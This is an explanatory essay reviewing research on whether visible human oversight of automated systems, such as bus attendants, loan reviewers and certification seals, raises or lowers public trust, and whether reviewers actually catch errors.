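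Adeel, Gangoiti and colleagues (2024), in *Passenger Experiences Onboard the Mi-Link Autonomous Bus Services*, surveyed people who rode an automated minibus in Oxfordshire in 2023. Of 115 respondents, 88% agreed that they had felt safe because a human operator was on board. The question combined feeling safe with a reason for it, so people who felt safe for some other reason may also have agreed. Many passengers were also unusually keen on technology; 63% said they were often among the first to try something new.

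The researchers also interviewed 12 passengers, and some of the answers come close to an alarm effect. One passenger would not have been too bothered by a bus without a driver before trying the service. After seeing the operator take over for what seemed like 60% of the journey, they would have been slightly more nervous about riding without an operator. Another wasn't "even slightly worried" with an operator handling the difficult parts, but wanted to see the bus drive itself much more before riding without one. Both were comfortable with the supervised bus but had doubts about the software.

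Twelve interviews can't show how common this reaction is. The passengers also reacted to the operator's interventions, which are much better evidence of unreliability than the operator's presence. An operator who never intervened might have made the same passengers more confident in the software. Most of the interviews came from the trial's first phase, and operators may have intervened less often later because engineers improved the bus during the trial.

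Banks could give customers similar evidence by publishing how often loan officers overturn the software's decisions. If officers reversed 15% of refusals, Kim would have reason to think the officers were paying attention and the software was poor. A rate of 0.1% could mean the software was excellent or the officers approved whatever it decided. Kim couldn't tell which without knowing how carefully they checked.

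Some bus passengers had looked forward to a driverless journey and were disappointed to see someone at the wheel. "It was just an ordinary bus," one said. This passenger doubted how automated the bus was, which isn't the same as thinking it drove badly.

Passengers may want an attendant for reasons unrelated to driving. In *Transit user perceptions of driverless buses*, Dong, DiScenna and Guerra (2019) surveyed 891 public transport users in the Philadelphia area. Two-thirds were willing to ride a driverless bus with an employee on board to monitor the bus and provide customer service, compared with 13% without one. *How Autonomous Bus Trials Affect Passengers’ Views*, by Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues, describes a Spanish trial in which women were more satisfied than men with an automated shuttle but more hesitant to ride alone. An attendant could reassure such passengers even if the bus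 never made a mistake.

The Philadelphia survey shows strong demand for attendants, but it can't show whether seeing one makes people think worse of the software. Many people already have a low opinion of it. In a YouGov (2025) poll of 1,002 US adults, 74% had little or no trust in driverless taxis, and 78% would choose a human driver even if the cost and convenience were the same. People this sceptical may suspect that the vehicle could fail whether or not they see an attendant.

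A system's mistake can make people want supervision. At the University of Utah, passengers whose shuttle had made an emergency stop were more likely to think its operator needed to intervene, according to a summary of Carriero, Crabtree and colleagues (2020) in *Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles*. So if a survey finds that people who want an attendant also doubt the bus, the doubt could be causing the wish for an attendant, rather than the reverse. The Utah operator also spent much of the time talking to passengers and trying to build their trust, which a silent attendant would not do.

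For *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, 119 people rode a shuttle in Berlin whose operator was introduced as a minute-taker to hide the supervision from them. Almost 90% were not at all or only slightly worried about their safety, according to U.S. DOT's *Almost 90 percent of automated shuttle bus riders surveyed* (2019). Passengers can evidently feel safe without knowing that someone is ready to take over. But the study had no comparison group that knew the operator's role, so it can't show whether knowing would have reassured or alarmed passengers.

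### Remote staff and other reasons for distrust

Some driverless vehicles get help from staff in a control room. *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles* (Brandt, 2024) points out that passengers can't see these operators, even when one is helping a vehicle that has stopped because it couldn't continue safely. Passengers may therefore first learn of the staff during a breakdown. If their trust then falls, the reason may be the breakdown rather than the oversight.

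People who learn about remote staff from the news may object for several reasons. They might conclude that the car isn't ready to drive by itself, which would be an alarm effect. They might also worry about the operators' pay and working conditions, dislike that someone can watch them through a camera, or feel that the company misled them by calling the car driverless.

A general question about trust would combine all these objections, although they call for different responses. A company could answer the complaint about deception by disclosing its remote staff from the start, but more people might then learn that the cars need help. Better pay would answer the objection about labour but wouldn't convince anyone that the car drives well. To find out whether people are alarmed about the car's reliability, researchers would have to ask how often they think it would get into difficulty without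 help.

People can also worry about jobs without doubting the system's reliability. One of the Oxfordshire passengers liked the technology but feared that it would put bus drivers out of work. A human operator might make the service more acceptable to that passenger, however well the bus drove.

### Learning labels and error notices

Describing an algorithm as still learning implies that it is imperfect, but can make people use it more. In five studies reported in *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), by Chacon, Kausel and colleagues, 1,167 participants made financial or health-related decisions with money at stake. They used algorithms with a "learning" label more than algorithms without one. Once the accuracy of the advice passed a certain threshold, further improvement also increased use more when the algorithm had the label.

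So admitting that an algorithm is imperfect doesn't have to reduce reliance on it. But the word "learning" also suggests that the algorithm will improve, and people might use it more for that reason, even if they think it makes more mistakes now. The label also didn't mention a supervisor, so the result is only indirect evidence about oversight.

An organisation could combine the two ideas by telling people that it uses reviewers' corrections to improve the system. A passenger on the Oxfordshire minibus found it reassuring that the bus was "learning as it goes", but the bus was improving because technicians adjusted the system by hand between journeys or phases of the trial. A label could easily encourage the same mistake about how a system improves.

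A company that displays a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" admits the problem without promising improvement, so we can't infer from Chacon and colleagues' result how people would react to the notice. If every chatbot displays the same notice, it gives users no reason to think one chatbot is worse than another, though it might still lower their opinion of chatbots in general.

Notices that ask users to check important answers are more like the advice in the 2026 phone experiment. People who read that advice felt more able to reduce their exposure than people who read the basic text (5.08 versus 4.54 on a seven-point scale). They also thought unprotected use was more dangerous, but did not trust the authorities significantly less. By analogy, a notice with practical advice might make people more wary of unchecked answers without damaging their trust in the company. This works only if people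 can check the answers, which Kim can't do with a credit model.

### What a null result can hide

When oversight fails to raise trust in an AI system, alarm may have cancelled out reassurance, or people may not have reacted to the oversight at all. Suppose that learning about a reviewer lowers Kim's trust by 0.3 points because the software seems worse, and raises it by 0.3 points because the reviewer can catch errors. The total change is zero, as it would be if Kim skipped the sentence about the reviewer or assumed that the reviewer did nothing.

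The null results for the loan reviewer in Yurrita and colleagues' 2023 experiment and for the certificate in Tausch and colleagues' experiment are not evidence that participants took either one as a sign that the system was unreliable.

Researchers could look for hidden disagreement by checking whether oversight makes people's ratings more varied. But if half of the participants gained half a point of trust and the other half lost half a point, a standard deviation of 1.5 would rise only to about 1.58. Detecting that increase reliably would take nearly 3,000 people in each group, far more than these experiments had.

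### How to isolate the alarm effect

A better experiment would give each participant one of three versions of Kim's letter. The first would say that a loan officer had reviewed the decision and that the bank had chosen to introduce these reviews. The second would describe the same review but say that the law required it of every bank. The third would replace the information about the review with an equally long sentence about something else, such as how the bank stores documents.

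Everyone would then estimate how many of 100 similar applications the AI would get wrong if nobody checked its decisions, and how many of the bank's final decisions would be wrong. A small payment for accurate estimates would encourage people to think about the numbers. The question about unchecked decisions might make people think about errors, but it would do so in every group.

If oversight alarms people, those who read about the voluntary review should estimate more unchecked errors than those who read about documents. If the compulsory review did not raise the estimate, people were probably inferring something from the bank's choice to add a review. If both reviews raised it equally, mentioning a check may only have reminded people that AI can fail. The researchers could also tell another group the system's true error rate, which should remove most of the alarm.

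The experiment would need about 540 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for phone masts. That sample is larger than is usual in this research, but recruiting it online would be affordable.

A similar experiment on a bus could separate the effect of an attendant's presence from the effect of what the attendant does. Some passengers would ride with an attendant who never touched the controls, some with one who took over at several planned points, and some with one disguised as a passenger. All would then rate how well the bus would drive with nobody on board to help. If only those who saw the attendant take over rated the bus lower, operators could keep a visible attendant without making the software seem worse, as long as the bus rarely needed help.

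## Does the reassurance last, and is it deserved?

Most of the experiments described so far measured trust within minutes of telling people about the oversight, before they had much chance to see how well the AI system worked. Someone who uses a system every day soon has better evidence of its quality than a certificate, but Kim, who may apply for one home loan in ten years, doesn't get that experience.

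The standard here is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. An announcement that raises trust improves people's judgement of a system they underrate but worsens it if they already overrate the system.

### After people have used the system

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a 2026 experiment in which 644 people worked online with an AI system that identifies bacterial infestations. The system was either certified or not, and either reliable or unreliable.

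Before using the system, people who saw a certificate trusted it more (3.53 on average, compared with 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87). This is one of the experiments in which a mark raised trust. But participants didn't yet know how well their system worked, so those with a certified but unreliable system presumably started out just as trusting as those whose certified system was reliable.

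But after participants had used the system, its reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance, and the certificate had no direct effect on either. In Tausch and colleagues' experiment, trust also depended heavily on whether the imaginary investments made money.

The certificate did seem to lower trust indirectly. An unreliable system fell further short of people's expectations if it was certified, and people who felt more let down trusted it less. But this mediation analysis, like the one in the holiday-rental experiment, can't prove that the disappointment caused the loss of trust.

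The certificate also made people more likely to follow correct advice from unreliable systems. This is useful because a poor system is sometimes right when its user is wrong, and a user who ignores it will miss those cases.

But appropriate reliance also means rejecting wrong advice, so a certificate improves decisions only if the extra correct advice people accept outweighs any extra wrong advice they accept.

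Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* that trust after use depends on how serious a system's mistakes are and when they happen, not only on how many there are. Two systems with the same error rate could therefore leave their users with different levels of trust, and at most one of those levels would accurately reflect that rate.

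Experience can correct misplaced trust only if people find out when the system is wrong. Kim will know that the bank refused the loan, but not whether the refusal was a mistake. The bank may never know either, because an applicant who doesn't get a loan has no chance to repay it. People in Kim's position could therefore stay reassured by a certificate or a reviewer for years, whether or not the reassurance is deserved.

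### When a supervised system fails

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, showed 368 people a news post about Fiat Chrysler recalling 4.8 million vehicles because of a cruise control problem. Half read that an algorithm had caused the defect, and half that employees had. The company then promised to prevent such errors by increasing supervision of manufacturing, either by managers or by technology.

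| Average attitude towards the brand | Promised more human supervision | Promised more technological supervision |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm caused the defect | 4.13 | 4.71 |
| Employees caused the defect | 4.63 | 4.15 |

After an algorithm's error, people thought less of the company if it promised human supervision. They seem to have preferred a remedy that matched the cause, with better technology for a technical fault and better management for a human one. The second row suggests this explanation, which is simpler than an alarm effect, but the difference there was only borderline statistically significant.

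In McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan advises companies to highlight technological supervision and suggests that it may be wiser not to publicise human supervision. The experiment doesn't fully support this advice, because every participant read a promise of some kind. A company that promised human supervision might still have done better than one that promised nothing. The study also measured attitudes to a car brand, and its managers supervised a factory rather than reviewing an algorithm's decisions one by one.

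Srinivasan and Abi's main finding was that people are usually more forgiving of a company when an algorithm makes the mistake, because they hold an algorithm less responsible than a person. One exception appeared in another of their experiments, in which 400 people read about a university that had wrongly rejected hundreds of Asian-American applicants. When the error was in how the university used test scores, people had a better opinion of the university if an algorithm was at fault (4.46, compared with 3.99 for human error). They had a worse opinion of it if an algorithm had misjudged applicants' personalities (3.76, compared with 4.28 for human error).

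A reviewer gives people someone to blame. If Kim's bank turned down hundreds of good applicants because of a calculation error, customers might forgive the software more easily than the loan officers who let the error through. Reviewers could then raise trust while things go well but make a scandal worse. These experiments didn't test that combination.

People also blamed the human in the reverse arrangement, in which AI corrects a human adviser. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) found that after poor performance, people lost trust mostly in the adviser rather than the AI assistant, and became less willing to use the service again. The way the AI was involved made no reliable difference.

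### More use and less accuracy

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether letting people intervene leads to better decisions and more trust. They ran the experiment in Switzerland in 2021 with 292 people, mostly students at a leading technical university.

Participants had to predict the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students in a national maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than 70% of test-takers. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject, their family's economic status and how many of their friends were not going to college.

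Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person who had done the task earlier. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Sele and Chugunova selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles for the same student.

One group had to submit the estimates unchanged. The other could adjust them freely, so each of its members was the human in the loop. No participant learned during the experiment how accurate any prediction had been.

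Everyone received 5 Swiss francs for taking part, plus a bonus for accuracy based on one of their 20 predictions, which the researchers picked at random. The bonus was 15 francs if that prediction was within 5 percentiles of the true result, and it fell by 3 francs for each further 5 percentiles of error. A prediction more than 25 percentiles off earned no bonus.

| | Had to submit the estimate unchanged | Could adjust it |
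|---|---|---|
| Chose the statistical model over a person | 66% | 73% |
| Average confidence in their predictions (0 to 100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error (percentiles) | 17.4 | 18.0 |

The chance to intervene made people more willing to use the algorithm and more confident in the results, but it made the results slightly worse. All three differences were statistically significant.

More worryingly, participants were less likely to adjust estimates that were at least 26 percentiles off (60%) than ordinary ones (64%). When they did adjust these very bad estimates, they changed them by less (9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3). These reviewers therefore didn't provide a safeguard against serious mistakes, which could have made them worth having even if they couldn't improve ordinary decisions.

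The reviewers had little chance of spotting a student whose result would differ from what the data suggested, because they had the same nine facts that the model used. Kim's loan officer could at least ask Kim for more information. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might have done better, although they point to earlier research suggesting that experts rely on algorithms too little.

The loss of accuracy was small, and greater use of an algorithm could make up for it. That couldn't happen in this experiment, because the human estimates were as good as the model's. In practice, the alternative to an algorithm is often less accurate. By a rough calculation from the table, letting people adjust the estimates would reduce errors overall if those who turned down the algorithm relied on something that was off by more than about 24 percentiles.

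Participants in this experiment gained confidence from having control themselves. Kim has no control over what the loan officer does, so the experiment is better evidence about doctors and managers who use AI as an adviser than about people waiting for a decision. Still, it shows that people can feel reassured without being better off. When asked how often a human should stay in the loop for important decisions, even these technology-friendly students gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

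### Why reviewers miss mistakes

A reviewer who has seen the AI's answer may find it hard to form an independent opinion. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants in simulated cases with help from what they thought was an AI system. Incorrect help swayed their judgements, particularly if they saw it before making up their own minds. Kim's bank could have its officers assess each file before opening the software's recommendation, but the software would then save them very little time.

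Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues point out that people often can't tell whether an AI recommendation is correct, so they follow some wrong ones and override some correct ones. Krass (2025) discusses two newer working papers with one of their authors, Alex Moehring of Purdue University, who studies why people and AI systems often gain nothing measurable by working together.

Overriding correct decisions matters more as the AI gets better. For example, a reviewer might catch half of a system's errors but wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. If the system makes 200 errors in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer removes 100 and adds 8, leaving 108. If the system makes only 20 errors, the same reviewer removes 10 and adds about 10, so the total hardly changes. A software update could therefore make a very useful reviewer useless without requiring any change to the notice customers see.

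People may also disagree about what counts as an error. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers employment services in which an algorithm recommends training for some job seekers and a caseworker makes the final decision. The officials who introduced the system may want to reduce long-term unemployment, while a caseworker may prefer to help whoever seems most motivated.

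Tschiatschek and colleagues show that overseers can greatly affect the outcome even if they are allowed to change only a limited number of decisions. Suppose an algorithm gives 50 of 100 training places to people who have been out of work for years. By changing just 20 of 1,000 decisions, caseworkers could take places from 10 of those people and give them to 10 applicants who have not been out of work that long, leaving the long-term unemployed with 40 places. Whether that is a correction or sabotage depends on whose goals should count. A job seeker who reads that "a caseworker made the final decision" can't tell from this which of the two it was.

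### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often require human oversight without checking whether it works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

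Green argues that these policies assume an ability that people mostly lack. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from the recommendations of algorithms that assess defendants' risk, but they tend to detain people whom the algorithm would release. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

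The evidence is mixed. Green mentions a study of a child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. Human oversight can evidently work in some offices, so an agency shouldn't assume that its own reviewers will either succeed or fail.

Green is more worried that ineffective oversight makes bad systems seem acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that a risk algorithm was imperfect but allowed judges to consider it when sentencing because they could use their discretion. Allegheny County similarly argued that its system would cause few unintended harms because its staff were willing to use their own judgement. If officials point to the reviewer whenever someone criticises the software, they have less reason to improve it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that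 sold the software can blame the employee who approved the decision.

The earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical AI systems shows roughly how large the false comfort could be. If the law requires oversight of all of them and people believe that reviewers catch half of the errors, they should expect 3.7% of final decisions to be wrong. If reviewers actually catch only a tenth of the errors, about 6.7% of final decisions are wrong, and people would trust the systems as if they made little more than half as many mistakes as they do.

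Green would keep human oversight, but an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The agency would then publish this explanation and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted would fail this test however many people supervised it.

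An agency could gather some of this evidence before the algorithm affects anybody. It could give reviewers old cases with known outcomes, add some wrong recommendations, and count how many of these the reviewers caught and how many correct ones they overturned. Reviewers would probably be more careful during a test than in their daily work, so the agency would have to repeat it later without warning. As with certification, a brief or friendly approval review could give a poor system more legitimacy than it had before.

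### Other reasons to have a reviewer

Someone could reply that Green and the accuracy experiments judge reviewers by too narrow a standard. Clark's *Humans in the Loop* summarises a legal paper that identifies nine possible roles for a human in an automated process. Correcting the system is only one of them, and another is to act as a backstop when it breaks down.

Having someone to hold responsible is another reason for reassurance, but only if that person has the time and authority to disagree with the software. Clark's summary gives the example of a person who has to take over an automated vehicle moments before a crash and then gets the blame, an arrangement that makes no one safer.

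Kim may also feel that a person should make the effort to consider where Kim's family will live, even if software would reach the same answer. The review would then be part of treating Kim with respect, which Wang and colleagues' job seekers may also have valued.

Appeals also have a practical advantage because they bring in new information. The reviewers in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could only reconsider the information the model already had. If Kim sends a letter from an employer confirming a return from parental leave, the officer can correct a mistake that the original file would not have revealed. Green objects that many people don't know they can appeal or can't afford to, and that even a successful appeal may come after the harm is done, as it would if Kim had already lost the house to another buyer.

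These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't justify a token review. An officer who spends ten seconds on each file doesn't treat Kim with respect, can't properly explain the decision, and won't notice the employer's letter. Banks can test these functions too, for example by checking whether officers read what applicants send and whether the reasons they give match the file.

The reply does affect how much trust is deserved. If a reviewer listens well but catches few mistakes, Kim has good reason to think the procedure is fair but little reason to think the decision is more likely to be right. The sentence "a loan officer reviewed your application" encourages both beliefs.

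### When worse websites carry the seal

Another problem with certification marks is that the systems with a mark may be worse than those without one. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman found this for websites with a seal from TRUSTe, the company that later paid a fine for failing to check sites properly. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, also by Edelman, reports that among more than 500,000 popular websites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

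The seal may have attracted worse websites, but it didn't make them worse. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer mainly attracts the people or companies that the other side would least like to deal with. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious one may gain a great deal. If the dubious shop can get the seal easily, it has more reason to apply than the well-known one.

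Suppose 300 of 10,000 websites are untrustworthy. If 20% of the untrustworthy sites and 10% of the trustworthy ones apply for a seal, the certifier receives 60 applications from untrustworthy sites and 970 from trustworthy ones. If it accepts them all, 5.8% of sealed sites will be untrustworthy, compared with 2.7% of unsealed sites. If it instead rejects four-fifths of the untrustworthy applicants and no others, only 1.2% of sealed sites will be untrustworthy, and visitors will be right to trust them more than unsealed sites.

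Certifiers may have little reason to be that strict. Edelman (2006) points out that a certifier paid for each certificate earns nothing by rejecting an applicant. A competing scheme, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that its seal did better.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. But the number of rejections matters less than which sites the certifier rejects. In the example above, 12% of applicants is at least twice the number of untrustworthy sites, so rejecting that many could remove all of them, but it would achieve nothing if the certifier picked the wrong ones.

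A better defence of the seal is that it concerned privacy, whereas Edelman took the ratings from SiteAdvisor, which used automated checks to identify risky websites. A site might follow its privacy policy and still be unpleasant to visit. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the study's summary discloses. The great majority of sites with the seal were trustworthy, so a visitor who relied on it would usually have come to no harm.

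The same incentives could affect certification marks for AI. In de Almeida and colleagues' experiments, a mark raised trust in systems that participants had no other way to judge. A company with a poor system gains most from a mark in that situation. But Edelman's data are about 20 years old and concern a different industry, so they can't show how today's AI certifiers behave.

### Can people tell real oversight from nominal oversight?

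People respond to differences between kinds of oversight when someone describes them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants considered decisions fairer if an official analysed every case. But the description usually comes from the organisation that wants to be trusted, and small omissions are hard to notice. Wang and colleagues' job seekers gave nearly full credit to a human who never saw the applications the AI had rejected.

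People may also want a kind of check they can't judge, like the verification seals in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues. Specialists can have difficulty too. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don't Trust the Process* that AI companies may be tempted to exaggerate how well their systems perform or how responsibly they built them. Outsiders often can't check these claims because companies restrict access to protect trade secrets, privacy and security.

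Even statistics about reviewers can mislead. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment adjusted 63% of the estimates, and their predictions became less accurate. In an annual report, that adjustment rate would look like diligent oversight. The bank would have to publish whether its officers' changes were right, as well as how many they made.

The most useful figure would come from the kind of test described above. If the bank mixed 100 files with known mistakes into its officers' normal work and they caught 30, Kim would know that the officers catch roughly 30% of such mistakes. To judge the review, Kim would also need to know how many correct decisions they overturned. An independent auditor could run the test so that the bank couldn't plant only obvious mistakes.

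A bank with poor results has a strong reason to keep them private. "Our officers caught 30 of 100 planted errors" may well reassure customers less than "A loan officer reviewed your application", even though the first gives them much better information. Banks with excellent reviewers would gain from publishing their results. Until they do, Kim will read much the same sentence whether a bank's officers catch most mistakes or almost none.
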